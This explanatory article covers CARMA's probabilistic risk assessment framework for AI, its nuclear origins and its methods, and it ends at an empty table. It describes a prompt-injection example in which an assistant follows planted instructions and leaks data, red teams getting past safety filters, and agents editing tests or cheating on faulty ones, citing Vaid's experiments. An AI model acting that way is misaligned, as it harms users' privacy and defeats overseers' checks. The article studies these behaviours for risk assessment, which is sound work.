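# CARMA's Probabilistic Risk Assessment Framework for AI

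## How nuclear risk assessment works and why CARMA changed it for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks possible accidents into sequences of events and estimates how likely and how severe each sequence is. Engineers use it for nuclear plants and spacecraft, where serious accidents are too rare to estimate their probability by counting past cases. Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Joe Rogero, Avyay Casheekar and Richard Mallah of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) adapted it to general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as large language models that can be used for many tasks. CARMA released a workbook, a spreadsheet that guides an assessor through the procedure, in October 2024. The preprint *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* followed in April 2025 and reached its third version that July.

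CARMA's framework, called PRA for AI, adapts nuclear risk assessment. Assessors go through an AI system's characteristics to look for hazards (conditions or events that could lead to harm), trace each hazard to a harm in society, and score it using bands of severity and likelihood.

### Three questions and two kinds of tree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, defines risk by three questions taken together: what could go wrong, how probable that is, and how bad the outcome would be. Kaplan and Garrick put the definition into symbols in 1981, and the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) reproduces it:

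$$R = \{(S_i, L_i, X_i)\}_c$$

Each $S_i$ is an accident scenario, $L_i$ its likelihood and $X_i$ its consequence. The subscript $c$ stands for "complete", meaning that the set has to contain every important scenario. Engineers often shorten this to probability times consequence, but a frequent small accident and a rare enormous one can have the same product.

An analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. An event tree works forward from it, branching on whether each safety system works or fails, until every branch ends in either a safe shutdown or a damaged core. A fault tree works backward from one failure, such as emergency injection not working, and maps the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

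In a small example with invented numbers, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Emergency injection should then pump water into the core, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it works, a long-term cooling system has to take over, which fails 1 time in 200. If injection fails, the operators can still start a backup pump, but 1 time in 10 they don't start it soon enough. This gives four possible sequences, and the frequency of each is the pipe-break frequency multiplied by the probabilities along its branch.

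| Emergency injection | Next line of defense | Frequency per million reactor-years | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Long-term cooling works | 985.05 | Safe |
| Works | Long-term cooling fails | 4.95 | Core damage |
| Fails | Operators start backup pump | 9 | Safe |
| Fails | Operators do not start it in time | 1 | Core damage |

Two of the sequences end in core damage, with a combined frequency of 5.95 per million reactor-years. The analyst repeats the calculation for every other initiating event (loss of outside power, fire, flood) and adds up the results. Suppose the others contribute 34 per million. The plant's core damage frequency is then about 40 per million reactor-years, or one in 25,000 reactor-years. The usual American benchmark is one in 10,000, so this imaginary plant passes.

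The tree also shows where to spend money. Long-term cooling fails half as often as emergency injection, but its failures account for five-sixths of the damage from pipe breaks because it has no backup.

The figure of 1 in 100 for emergency injection would come from a fault tree. Suppose the system has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 20, and either can do the job alone. If they fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 400. But both draw on one power supply, which fails 3 times in 400. Adding the two gives 4 in 400, or 1 in 100. A third pump would prevent at most a quarter of these failures, since the shared supply causes the rest. Analysts call the loss of both pumps to one shared fault a common-cause failure, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* singles out such problems.

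Core damage is a stand-in for the harm to the public that the regulator wants to limit. One of the NRC's safety goals is that a plant should raise cancer deaths among its neighbors by no more than 0.1 percent. That increase is hard to compute, and core damage frequency is easier, so a Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. Level 2 goes on to the radioactive release, and Level 3 to deaths, illness and economic loss, with the uncertainty growing at each level.

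### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The first full assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had commissioned it partly to reassure the public. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that earlier estimates of the probability of a major accident ranged from one in 500 years of operation to figures so small that the staff thought them useless. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led nearly 60 experts, who for the first time combined fault trees and event trees into one method.

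The commission had expected a meltdown probability of about one in a million, but the draft put it at one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the large pipe rupture that designers had planned for.

Critics attacked the calculations, and a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis agreed with many of their criticisms. According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, Lewis's group praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of an executive summary that passed over the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission disavowed that summary but still supported wider use of PRA (NRC, 1979). Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and operator error. Rasmussen's team had flagged both, so its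 ranking of weaknesses proved more useful than its headline probability.

### Why the method does not carry over unchanged

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that several assumptions behind nuclear risk assessment do not hold for AI. Nuclear analysts have already faced a version of each problem, so the question in each case is how much is new.

**A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates.** An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures. Nobody can do this with the billions of learned numbers inside a language model, despite research on interpreting them.

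Nuclear risk analysts can't break a human operator down into parts as they can a machine. Human reliability analysis instead estimates the chance of a mistake from the operator's training, the procedures and the conditions of the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that nuclear assessments assume far fewer worker errors than operating experience shows. Still, the operator is one uncertain element among thousands of pumps and valves with service records, while in an AI assessment most of the system is uncertain.

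**Failure data are scarce.** The NRC acknowledges that nuclear accidents are also too rare for PRA to be checked against accident statistics. Its confidence in PRA rests instead on measured failure rates for components, along with reviews and studies of near misses. AI has much less evidence of this kind. A former ExxonMobil engineer writes in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series, that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models, while "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks."

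Expert judgment can fill the gap, as it did for parts of nuclear PRA, but experts' estimates can differ enormously. Wellock reports that around 1970, General Electric and the regulator's staff disagreed over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while the staff put the failure rate of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000. CARMA asks for orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. This avoids false precision, but it would not have settled a dispute in which the estimates differed by eleven orders of magnitude.

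**An AI system can develop new ways to fail.** Under pressure to meet an objective, it may find a way around its specification that its designers never considered, which a valve in a nuclear plant cannot do. Its behavior can also change with fine-tuning or a new release. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing its risk to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation."

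Nuclear analysts know a milder form of this as the problem of the subscript $c$, which is that no method guarantees they have thought of every scenario. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had calculated a core damage frequency of about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. The National Research Council found that the operator's assessments covered only events that start inside the plant and assumed that a reactor without power could draw power from a neighboring reactor. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami invalidated both simplifications. The problem is still milder for reactors, because tsunamis do not adapt to engineers' defenses and the list of ways a reactor can fail stays fairly stable between updates, which most American plants make about every three years. An AI assessor has to list the failures of a system that may itself be searching for them. This is the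 strongest of the four reasons because better data alone would not remove it.

**The harms spread through society.** A Level 3 nuclear assessment also follows harm beyond the plant, and weather makes it the least certain level. But it mostly tracks a physical substance, while harm from AI may travel through markets, elections or people's trust in what they read, and people change their behavior in response. Nuclear practice offers limited help here, since the National Research Council noted in 2014 that only a few American plants had Level 3 assessments and that those were generally dated. Nuclear regulators could stop at core damage because they had agreed on how it relates to public health. PRA for AI has no equivalent stopping point, so its assessors must carry every scenario through to the harm.

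### The case against current methods

Wisakanto and colleagues examine six methods that developers already have and might use instead of nuclear PRA. Their main objection is that testing of any kind gives only a lower bound on what a system can do. If a tester fails to get a model to write working malware, that is weak evidence that the model cannot, since a better prompt, an added tool or further training might have succeeded.

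Many safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, in effect measure general ability, so a more capable model looks safer. Models also soon reach the maximum score. Evaluations, which probe a particular system for dangerous abilities, cover only the harms someone thought of beforehand. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, rarely convert their findings into a measure of risk, and capable models may detect that they are being tested.

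The other three methods are ways of organizing evidence. Company scaling policies set out which safeguards a developer will adopt as its models become more capable. The paper criticizes them for using coarse risk categories and narrow threat models, lacking numerical thresholds, and treating continued scaling as the default. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its writers may define that use too narrowly, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Auditors inside a company have more access but less independence than those outside it.

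Much of this is fair, but PRA for AI still has the lower-bound problem because its assessors draw on the same tests. In one of the paper's examples, a red team gets past a safety filter 30 percent of the time, and the assessor enters that figure as partial evidence for one step in a chain leading to harm. The framework adds a requirement that assessors estimate the rest of the chain and record their reasoning.

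The authors also rate the methods as high (H), medium (M) or low (L) on nine criteria. This is a selection from their table, which has no row for red teaming.

| Criterion | Benchmarks (private test set) | Evaluations | Scaling policies | Safety cases | Deep audits | PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | H | H | L | M | H | M |
| Good proxy for safety | L | M | M | H | H | H |
| Coverage of threats to society | M | L | L | M | L | H |
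| Allows for failed safeguards | L | M | L | L | M | H |
| Guides the search for threats | M | L | M | M | L | H |
| Guided by system properties | L | L | L | M | L | H |
| Supports looking ahead | L | L | M | H | L | H |
| Enforces objectivity | H | M | L | L | M | L |
| Considers severity of harm | L | M | M | H | M | H |

PRA gets seven high ratings, while no other method in the full table gets more than three. The framework's designers assigned these ratings themselves. CARMA's project page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, attributes them to "expert analysis". Several of the criteria describe what the designers set out to do, so the table is better evidence of their aims than of the framework's performance. The low rating for objectivity is the most informative entry, because with it the designers concede that the results depend heavily on who does the assessing.

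### Company practice and regulation in 2026

The complaint about missing numbers still applies. In December 2025 the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Nine months later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in risk modeling. Companies do have written processes, and they have published more safety frameworks in the meantime. It is less clear whether outside scrutiny is still lacking, but Jackson and colleagues still list independent evaluation among the things progress depends on.

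The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act commits signatories with the most advanced models to both estimating and modeling systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" modeling methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define them. A developer could use PRA for AI to meet this requirement, or an alternative such as a Bayesian network, which links events by their conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues call CARMA's framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so the endorsement is not independent.

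## Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

PRA for AI begins with a search for hazards, which Wisakanto and colleagues organize by aspect. An aspect is a characteristic of the AI system, its surroundings or the world it could harm.

| Category | What it covers | Examples | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, autonomy | 32 |
| Domain knowledge | Fields where expertise could enable harm | Life and environmental sciences | 5 |
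| Affordances | Inputs, configurations and surroundings that let the system act | Tool access, release process | 6 |
| Impact domains | Parts of life or nature where harm falls | Personal privacy, biodiversity | 18 |

Capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances are source aspects, where a risk can start, and impact domains are terminal aspects, where the harm ends up. For example, if an AI system helps someone make a dangerous virus, its grasp of virology is domain knowledge, its skill at planning experiments is a capability, and its account with a company that makes DNA to order is an affordance. The resulting illness falls in an impact domain.

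### From category to hazard

The taxonomy has five levels. Its four categories divide into ten aspect groups, which divide into 61 aspects. The last two levels are hazard clusters and, below them, individual hazards.

One branch leads to phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or access. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the techniques that attackers use against computer systems, lists phishing as a way to gain initial access. An assessor who asks what AI would add might arrive at spear phishing, in which a model tailors each message to one victim. The branch then runs as follows:

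- **Category:** domain knowledge
- **Aspect group:** high-risk knowledge domain
- **Aspect:** social sciences
- **Hazard cluster:** psychology and cognitive science
- **Hazard:** AI-driven spear phishing

The paper places spear phishing under psychology and cognitive science, a cluster that fits most naturally within the social sciences aspect. An assessor could also reach it from the capability called psychosocial navigation, or from the impact domain of personal privacy and security. This overlap is deliberate. It produces some duplicates, but an assessor who misses a hazard under one heading may find it under another.

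Only the upper three levels are meant to be comprehensive. The clusters and hazards are examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system they are assessing. Besides MITRE ATT&CK, the paper recommends catalogs for particular fields, such as finance and biosecurity, and general collections of AI risks. The largest collection it mentions is the AI Risk Repository, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Assessors can also think of hazards themselves, with help from outside experts or a language model.

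In practice, assessors may have to supply nearly all the clusters and hazards themselves. The paper says they can look these up in the workbook, but PRA for AI's workbook page lists both levels as upcoming features. CARMA publishes the upper levels in *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, but as of February 2026 it had not added examples of the lower two.

### Bottleneck analysis

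Bottleneck analysis is one of three techniques assessors use to identify hazards from an aspect. They raise one aspect to the highest level the system could plausibly reach while holding all the others fixed. They then ask what new harms become possible, and at what level.

The framework has nine-level scales to help with this. On the scale for "world model richness", a system at level 5 can reason about alternatives and long-term effects, while one at level 6 can also model what other agents believe and might do. An assessor might consider an assistant at level 5 that writes fluently and can send email, then raise only its world model to level 6. The assistant could now predict how a victim would react to each lie and adjust a fraud as it went along, so level 6 is the threshold to watch for this hazard. The top of the scale is less useful because it is hard to imagine a test for level 8,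 where the system's world model extends into "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence".

For an impact domain, assessors instead vary how vulnerable society is. For collective epistemics, or how a society works out what is true, they ask how far public knowledge would have to deteriorate before existing AI could exploit it on a large scale.

Capabilities tend to rise together, which complicates the analysis. Suppose a system's planning, coding and autonomy are all at level 5, and it could run a cyberattack on its own only if all three reached level 6.

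| Case | Planning | Coding | Autonomy | Attack possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's system | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Assessor raises planning | 7 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Assessor raises planning and coding | 7 | 7 | 5 | No |
| Next release | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Bottleneck analysis finds harms that become possible after one improvement. It misses this harm, which requires three small improvements, and raising two aspects at once misses it too. A single round of training can produce all three improvements.

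Wisakanto and colleagues do not reply directly to this. They emphasize that AI abilities are uneven, and that a system may be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. That is a good reason to look at aspects separately, but uneven abilities can still improve together. CARMA does recognize this danger. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* lists a system that "gains multiple dangerous capabilities at once" as an example of cascading failure.

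Two other parts of the method reduce the problem. When assessors study an impact domain, they consider the whole system at its maximum plausible capability, so they may find the cyberattack by starting from the power grid. They can also define the assessment to include expected future versions. A simple fix would be to run the analysis twice, once from today's levels and once from those expected of the next release. In the example above, the second run would start at level 6 and find the attack immediately.

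### Competence and incompetence

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look under every source aspect for both competence-based hazards, where an AI system does harm by succeeding at something people don't want, and incompetence-based hazards, where it does harm by failing at something people do want.

Engineers can already measure many kinds of failure, using metrics such as accuracy and robustness. Competence-based hazards, in which a system causes harm by succeeding, are harder to test for, because a system can reach a goal in many ways and a tester has to think of the harmful ones in advance. The authors also expect these hazards to cause larger harms than failures do.

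The framework's examples for reasoning only partly support this. At the mild end, a capable system discovers a new scam that steals about $20 million, while a flawed one relies on outdated reasoning. At the catastrophic end, a capable system creates new weapons of mass destruction, but a flawed one also causes a catastrophe by overlooking a crucial possibility when advising on geopolitical strategy. Its mistake is catastrophic because people trusted its advice, which they would be unlikely to do unless it was good at most other things. The worst failures therefore tend to involve competence as well, which supports the framework's advice to look for combinations of the two.

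An agent that games its reward is harder to classify as competent or incompetent. Told to make a program pass its tests, it might edit the tests, which satisfies its developers' measure without doing the job they wanted done. The authors concede that one could trace every failure to a bad specification or design, but they defend the distinction as a useful way to look at hazards. They ask whether the system executed its task badly or executed it well with a harmful result. By that criterion the agent is competent. Yet it also fits their description of incompetence, since it appears to try to do what people want and doesn't do it. Their examples also put similar behavior in both categories, with "runaway goal optimization" under competence and misunderstanding human aims under incompetence at the same level of severity.

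The label does not affect the risk score, so a wrong label does little damage as long as someone records the hazard. The label matters more when a developer chooses a remedy. A more capable model should make fewer honest coding mistakes, but it may also find more ways to cheat. A developer who labels test-editing as incompetence may expect the next model to solve the problem, when that model could make it worse.

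### Interaction analysis

Assessors then look at aspects in pairs and ask whether the combination creates a new route to harm, worsens an existing risk, or changes that risk's character.

The paper's fullest example has three aspects. A system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a computer network could plan a sophisticated attack, which the authors say would be impossible without all three. The example fits poorly with a method based on pairs. An assessor who combines reasoning with cybersecurity knowledge will probably notice the attack if the system already has privileged access, but won't find it by examining any pair if the system is weak in all three aspects.

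There are far too many triples of aspects to check them all. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 triples, while the ten aspect groups form 45 pairs. At ten minutes each, one assessor would need about a day for the group pairs, 38 working days for the aspect pairs and three years for the triples.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept this limit and advise assessors to find combinations of three or more by cataloging known threats and thinking up new ones. That is sensible, but it means that to find these combinations, assessors depend largely on the familiar lists of threats that the taxonomy was supposed to improve on.

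Pairing groups of aspects rather than individual aspects saves time but can miss interactions. The pair "reasoning and agency" represents 48 pairs of aspects, and an assessor will not think about each one. Pairing different groups also leaves out 161 pairs whose aspects belong to the same group, such as autonomy and persistence of intent (how steadily a system sticks to a goal). Even so, a rough check of pairs is better than ignoring interactions. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified.

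### How much the search covers

Wisakanto and colleagues use "systematic hazard coverage" to mean that assessors sample hazards from every part of the taxonomy, when they might otherwise have picked the risks that people discuss most. They do not claim that anyone can list every way AI might cause harm.

Assessors who follow the procedure consider all 61 aspects but decide how long to search for hazards under each one, so two teams could find quite different hazards. The authors say that the standard for having looked enough depends on the aspect, the context and the available information, and they require assessors to record why they stopped.

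The authors chose breadth over depth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good choice for a first pass, since a developer learns nothing about risks to the financial system from a detailed study of bioweapons. But a team with 200 hours could spend little more than three on each aspect, even if it ignored interactions. That may be enough time to find that a system's knowledge of biology deserves attention, but specialists would still have to work out how dangerous it is.

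Nuclear analysts have a similar problem when they list initiating events, but physics narrows their search. A reactor core overheats when it produces more heat than the cooling systems remove, so analysts can search the plant for anything that would upset this balance and compare their list with events at other plants. They can still miss something, as the assessments at Fukushima showed. Harm from general-purpose AI has no single physical condition to work backward from, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that assessors can specify the AI's failure modes in advance.

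An aspect also differs from an initiating event because it has no frequency. A pipe can break once in 1,000 years, but autonomy is a lasting property of a system. Assessors therefore have to identify an event that sets the harm in motion before they can estimate a likelihood. The taxonomy helps them decide where to look, and PRA for AI suggests several such events, including a hostile user getting past the system's safeguards, fine-tuning that changes its behavior, and a sudden jump in its capabilities.

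It is also hard to judge whether the 61 aspects are the right ones. The authors say they derived the taxonomy from first principles, by asking what an AI system needs to perceive its environment, process information and act. They left the details to a separate paper, *An Aspect-Oriented Taxonomy of AI Hazards*, which does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. Without it, readers cannot tell why there are eight aspects of reasoning but only five fields of dangerous knowledge.

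The aspects appear to leave a gap around what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. No aspect is devoted to honesty or willingness to deceive, and the closest are moral reasoning and persistence of intent. The framework treats deception mainly as something that becomes possible once reasoning is good enough, and it addresses misalignment later, as one of the ways a risk spreads. An assessor could therefore find the same hazard for a model that would deceive its users and for one that merely could, and the difference would have to be reflected in the likelihood estimate.

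CARMA concedes that no search will find every risk. It expects assessors to find risks that experts understand but current tests overlook, and to anticipate others whose general nature is clear, such as a sudden gain in ability. For unknown unknowns, which nobody has thought of or would yet understand, it recommends repeated assessments and an ample safety margin, but doesn't say how large the margin should be.

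They also warn that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples provided and overlook stranger risks. The workbook makes this more likely by giving examples of harm for each aspect group at every level of severity. Someone who has just read about a $20 million scam will find it easier to think of another scam than of something new. Assessors could counter this by listing their own hazards for each aspect before reading the examples.

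## Risk pathway modeling

The hazard search gives assessors a characteristic of the AI system and a part of society it could damage. Assessors then have to describe the risk pathway, the chain of causal steps from one to the other, which has six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate these elements with an AI assistant that looks up documents in a database before it answers. An attacker plants a document in the database, which causes private data to leak.

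| Element | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system characteristic where the pathway starts | Autonomous data management, which lets the assistant take in outside documents |
| Source aspect-adjacent hazard | The first danger this characteristic creates | An attacker can introduce a document with false data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | A state the risk passes through | The assistant processes the document and adds it to the database |
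| Propagation operator | The mechanism that carries the risk onward | During a routine query, the assistant retrieves the document and follows its instructions |
| Terminal aspect-adjacent hazard | The last danger before the harm | The assistant sends sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | The part of life or nature where the harm falls | Individuals' privacy and security |

The harm, a breach of confidentiality, happens within the terminal aspect. The paper does not specify which of its listed operators applies here, but "adversarial exploitation", in which someone designs inputs to make a system fail, fits best. Longer pathways can have many intermediate steps and several operators.

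### Working forward and backward

Forward chaining, like an event tree, starts from the system and works toward possible harms. The assessor asks what could happen once the assistant accepts outside documents. An attacker may plant a document containing hidden instructions, and a screening tool may miss it. If a later query retrieves the document, the assistant may follow the instructions and email customer records to the attacker, delete files, or give an employee a false answer.

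Backward chaining starts from the leak, like a fault tree. For private data to leak through the assistant, it must be able to read the data, it must have a way to send them out, and something must prompt it to do so. The prompt could come from a poisoned document, a malicious user, or an employee who asks it to share the wrong file. Forward chaining from the database would have missed the last two. Working backward also shows that all three causes need an outgoing channel, so restricting that channel would block them all, while screening documents would block only the first.

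The two chains meet easily here because every step happens inside one company's software, but they may never meet on a pathway from persuasive writing to a weakened democracy. According to PRA for AI's project page, full causal pathways often remain "uncertain or unknowable", so assessors have to use judgment to fill in the missing steps.

### Propagation operators

The paper lists 26 propagation operators in seven categories. Each has a name and a short description of how a risk spreads, grows or changes. Four of them are:

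- **Accrual:** a serious event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over a longer period.
- **Correlation:** many users or copies of a system make similar decisions, causing harm that tests of a single copy would not reveal.
- **Entrainment:** use of the system creates habits or pressures that keep people using it and draw in others.
- **Untargeted misuse:** careless or exploratory use causes harm, for example when a developer releases AI-written code without checking it.

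In the paper's health care example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses that disadvantage one group of patients. The small harms add up as more doctors use it. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group faces the same bias elsewhere (correlation). Medical practice then adapts to rely on these systems (entrainment), and a flaw in one product becomes a public health problem.

CARMA's Probabilistic Risk Assessment Framework for AI uses the term "accrual" for the adding up, but its table uses "accumulation" for small harms that add up. The difference matters because accumulation makes a harm larger while accrual makes it more likely, and the framework scores size and likelihood separately.

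The framework doesn't give equations for the operators. An assessor could write a simple one for accrual, but not for entrainment. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each month, and the months are independent, the chance that it happens within five years is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45 percent.

Assessors may use economic models or simulations where available, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect structured expert judgment to be the usual method for steps that involve society. In the health care example, assessors could measure the bias by testing the system on patient records. They would have to consult people who know hospitals and look at how earlier tools spread to estimate how soon doctors would stop checking the system's diagnoses.

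The operators therefore work best as prompts. Assessors can apply an operator to a finished pathway and see whether it suggests another pathway. For example, applying correlation to the poisoned document suggests that thousands of companies' assistants might read the same public web page, in which case one document would cause leaks at all of them. The list is less useful as a model of cause and effect because it mixes different kinds of things. Misalignment, a mismatch between a system's goals and those of its users or society, is a cause of harm, while accrual describes how probability grows with time and "economic effect" describes where the harm ends up.

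### Failures that have not happened yet

Many of the harms the framework is meant to assess have never occurred. In the framework, "prospective analysis" means reasoning about such failures from whatever evidence exists. Assessors search for new ways the AI system could fail, project how its abilities will change, and combine the results with theory and expert opinion. They start with what they know well and work step by step toward what they know less well.

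Suppose a red team finds that the document assistant follows hidden instructions in 1 of 20 planted documents, and the developer plans to let the next version make payments. Nobody has lost money this way, but an assessor can combine these facts to add theft as a pathway. This pathway goes only one step beyond the evidence. A scenario in which many assistants work together to steal a bank's funds goes several steps further, and each step adds uncertainty.

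The argument for prospective analysis is that developers and regulators who wait for proof will act too late on the worst risks. One objection is that people can mistake a plausible story for evidence. Writing down the assumptions helps critics find the weak step but doesn't show whether that step is true. An appendix lists more than 30 techniques, including "deception vector analysis", but doesn't explain how to use them.

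### From steps to a probability

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors estimate each step and combine the results. The paper gives a simplified version with three factors:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability that someone misuses the capability if it exists. The result applies to a set period, such as one year, and assessors convert it into a Likelihood Level.

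If an assessor can only place each of three factors between 1 and 10 percent, their product lies between $0.01^3$ (one in a million) and $0.1^3$ (one in a thousand). The scenario's probability is then uncertain by a factor of a thousand, even though each step's is uncertain by only a factor of ten.

The result reaches either extreme only if all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, and every value in each range is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the result has a 90% chance of falling between about 5 and 200 in a million. But the errors may be related, because someone who is too optimistic about the first step may well be too optimistic about the other two.

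Test results can narrow these ranges, though less than they seem to. The paper's red-team example has a 30 percent success rate against a safety filter. The three-factor formula has no separate factor for getting past the filter, so the assessor has to split the misuse factor into the probability that someone tries and the probability that they get past the filter if they do. The 30 percent rate is evidence only about the second probability, not about how many people will try or whether they could do any harm with what they obtain.

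Even for that step, 30 percent may be the wrong number. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding, someone who tries ten times has a $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. If the filter instead always misses the same three kinds of request in ten and always catches the rest, repeating a blocked request won't help. Real attackers may also be more or less skilled than the red team. CARMA therefore tells assessors to consider the test conditions before using the figure.

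A larger error comes from multiplying steps as if they were independent. Imagine a cyberattack in which an AI system has to write malware, avoid detection and spread through a network. Experts think there is a 10 percent chance that the next model will be very good at hacking. If it is, it will complete each step 90 percent of the time, and if not, only 1 percent of the time. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 9.9 percent chance of success, and multiplying the three gives about 1 in 1,000. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

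$$0.1 \times 0.9^3 + 0.9 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.073$$

That is about 1 in 14, so the shortcut understates the risk by a factor of 75. Each step's probability is within the 1-to-10 percent range of the earlier example, but the result is far above that example's upper limit of one in a thousand.

Assessors make this mistake if they ask experts about each step separately and multiply the answers, instead of making every factor conditional on the steps before it, as the formula requires. The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues gives writing malware and evading detection as examples of abilities that tend to improve together. Dependence can also lower a risk, for instance when a break-in alerts defenders, who then stop the next step.

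### Overlapping pathways, feedback and shared failures

To combine the probabilities of several pathways, assessors need to know what conditions the pathways share. Suppose ten pathways lead to a data leak, each with a probability of 1 percent. The total probability is 10 percent if no two ever occur together, but only 1 percent if all ten occur in exactly the same circumstances, such as when an administrator leaves the outgoing channel open. Any total also omits the pathways nobody thought of, which is why workshop participants suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds.

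Some harms also feed back into their causes. Doctors might enter biased diagnoses in patient records, and developers might train the next model on those records, making the bias worse each time. Assessors can describe this loop in words or repeat the chain for each round, but the framework has no method for calculating where the bias would level off.

Wisakanto and colleagues also call for methods to model correlated failures across several AI systems. These resemble common-cause failures in nuclear engineering, such as two pumps stopping because their shared power supply fails, although AI agents, unlike pumps, can also copy each other.

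Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade them to work around the test, so an honest agent either failed it or reported the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated by writing code that passed the faulty test. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

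If a harm requires two agents to cheat, an assessor who tested one agent alone and assumed independence would estimate its probability as 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5 percent. If the second agent sees that the first one's cheat was accepted, the estimate becomes 0.07 × 0.94, or 6.6 percent, about 13 times higher. Testing a single agent can therefore greatly understate the risk, although this calculation is rough because the 0.07 and 0.94 figures come from different experiments.

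In one experiment, an AI code reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. An assessor who modeled the reviewer as a barrier that works 99 percent of the time would have overestimated its protection by missing the risk that agents cheat after seeing an earlier cheat in the record.

Vaid also found something like a feedback loop. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. When honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

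PRA for AI covers part of this with its correlation operator, which would prompt an assessor to test teams as well as single agents. But the operator can't be used to predict whether 2 percent or 44 percent of agents will cheat. Those numbers can only come from experiments, and they may not apply to other systems or tasks. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the network experiment. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

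### Bayesian networks and scenario-based estimation

CARMA's Probabilistic Risk Assessment Framework for AI suggests Bayesian networks for pathways that overlap. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows to each event from the factors that affect it, and a table giving the event's probability for every combination of those factors. The hacking example can be drawn as a small network in which one factor, the model's hacking skill, has arrows to all three steps of the attack.

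This network gives the correct answer of 7 percent, and assessors can update it with test results. If a test shows that the model can write the malware, the probability that it is very good at hacking rises from 10 to 91 percent. The probability that it completes both remaining steps rises from 8 to 74 percent. An assessor who assumed the steps were independent would have left that figure at 1 percent.

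*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a model poses too much cyber risk. Its case study is phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing and automate attacks but can also help defenders.

The workshop paper compares this proposal with scenario-based estimation, which Malcolm Murray (SaferAI) and others developed. Jackson and Murray, like Wisakanto, are co-authors of the paper, so they were comparing their own methods.

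In scenario-based estimation, analysts choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. They use historical data to estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then use the AI's benchmark scores to judge how much it would raise each figure. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times with random values drawn from the experts' ranges.

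| | PRA for AI | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
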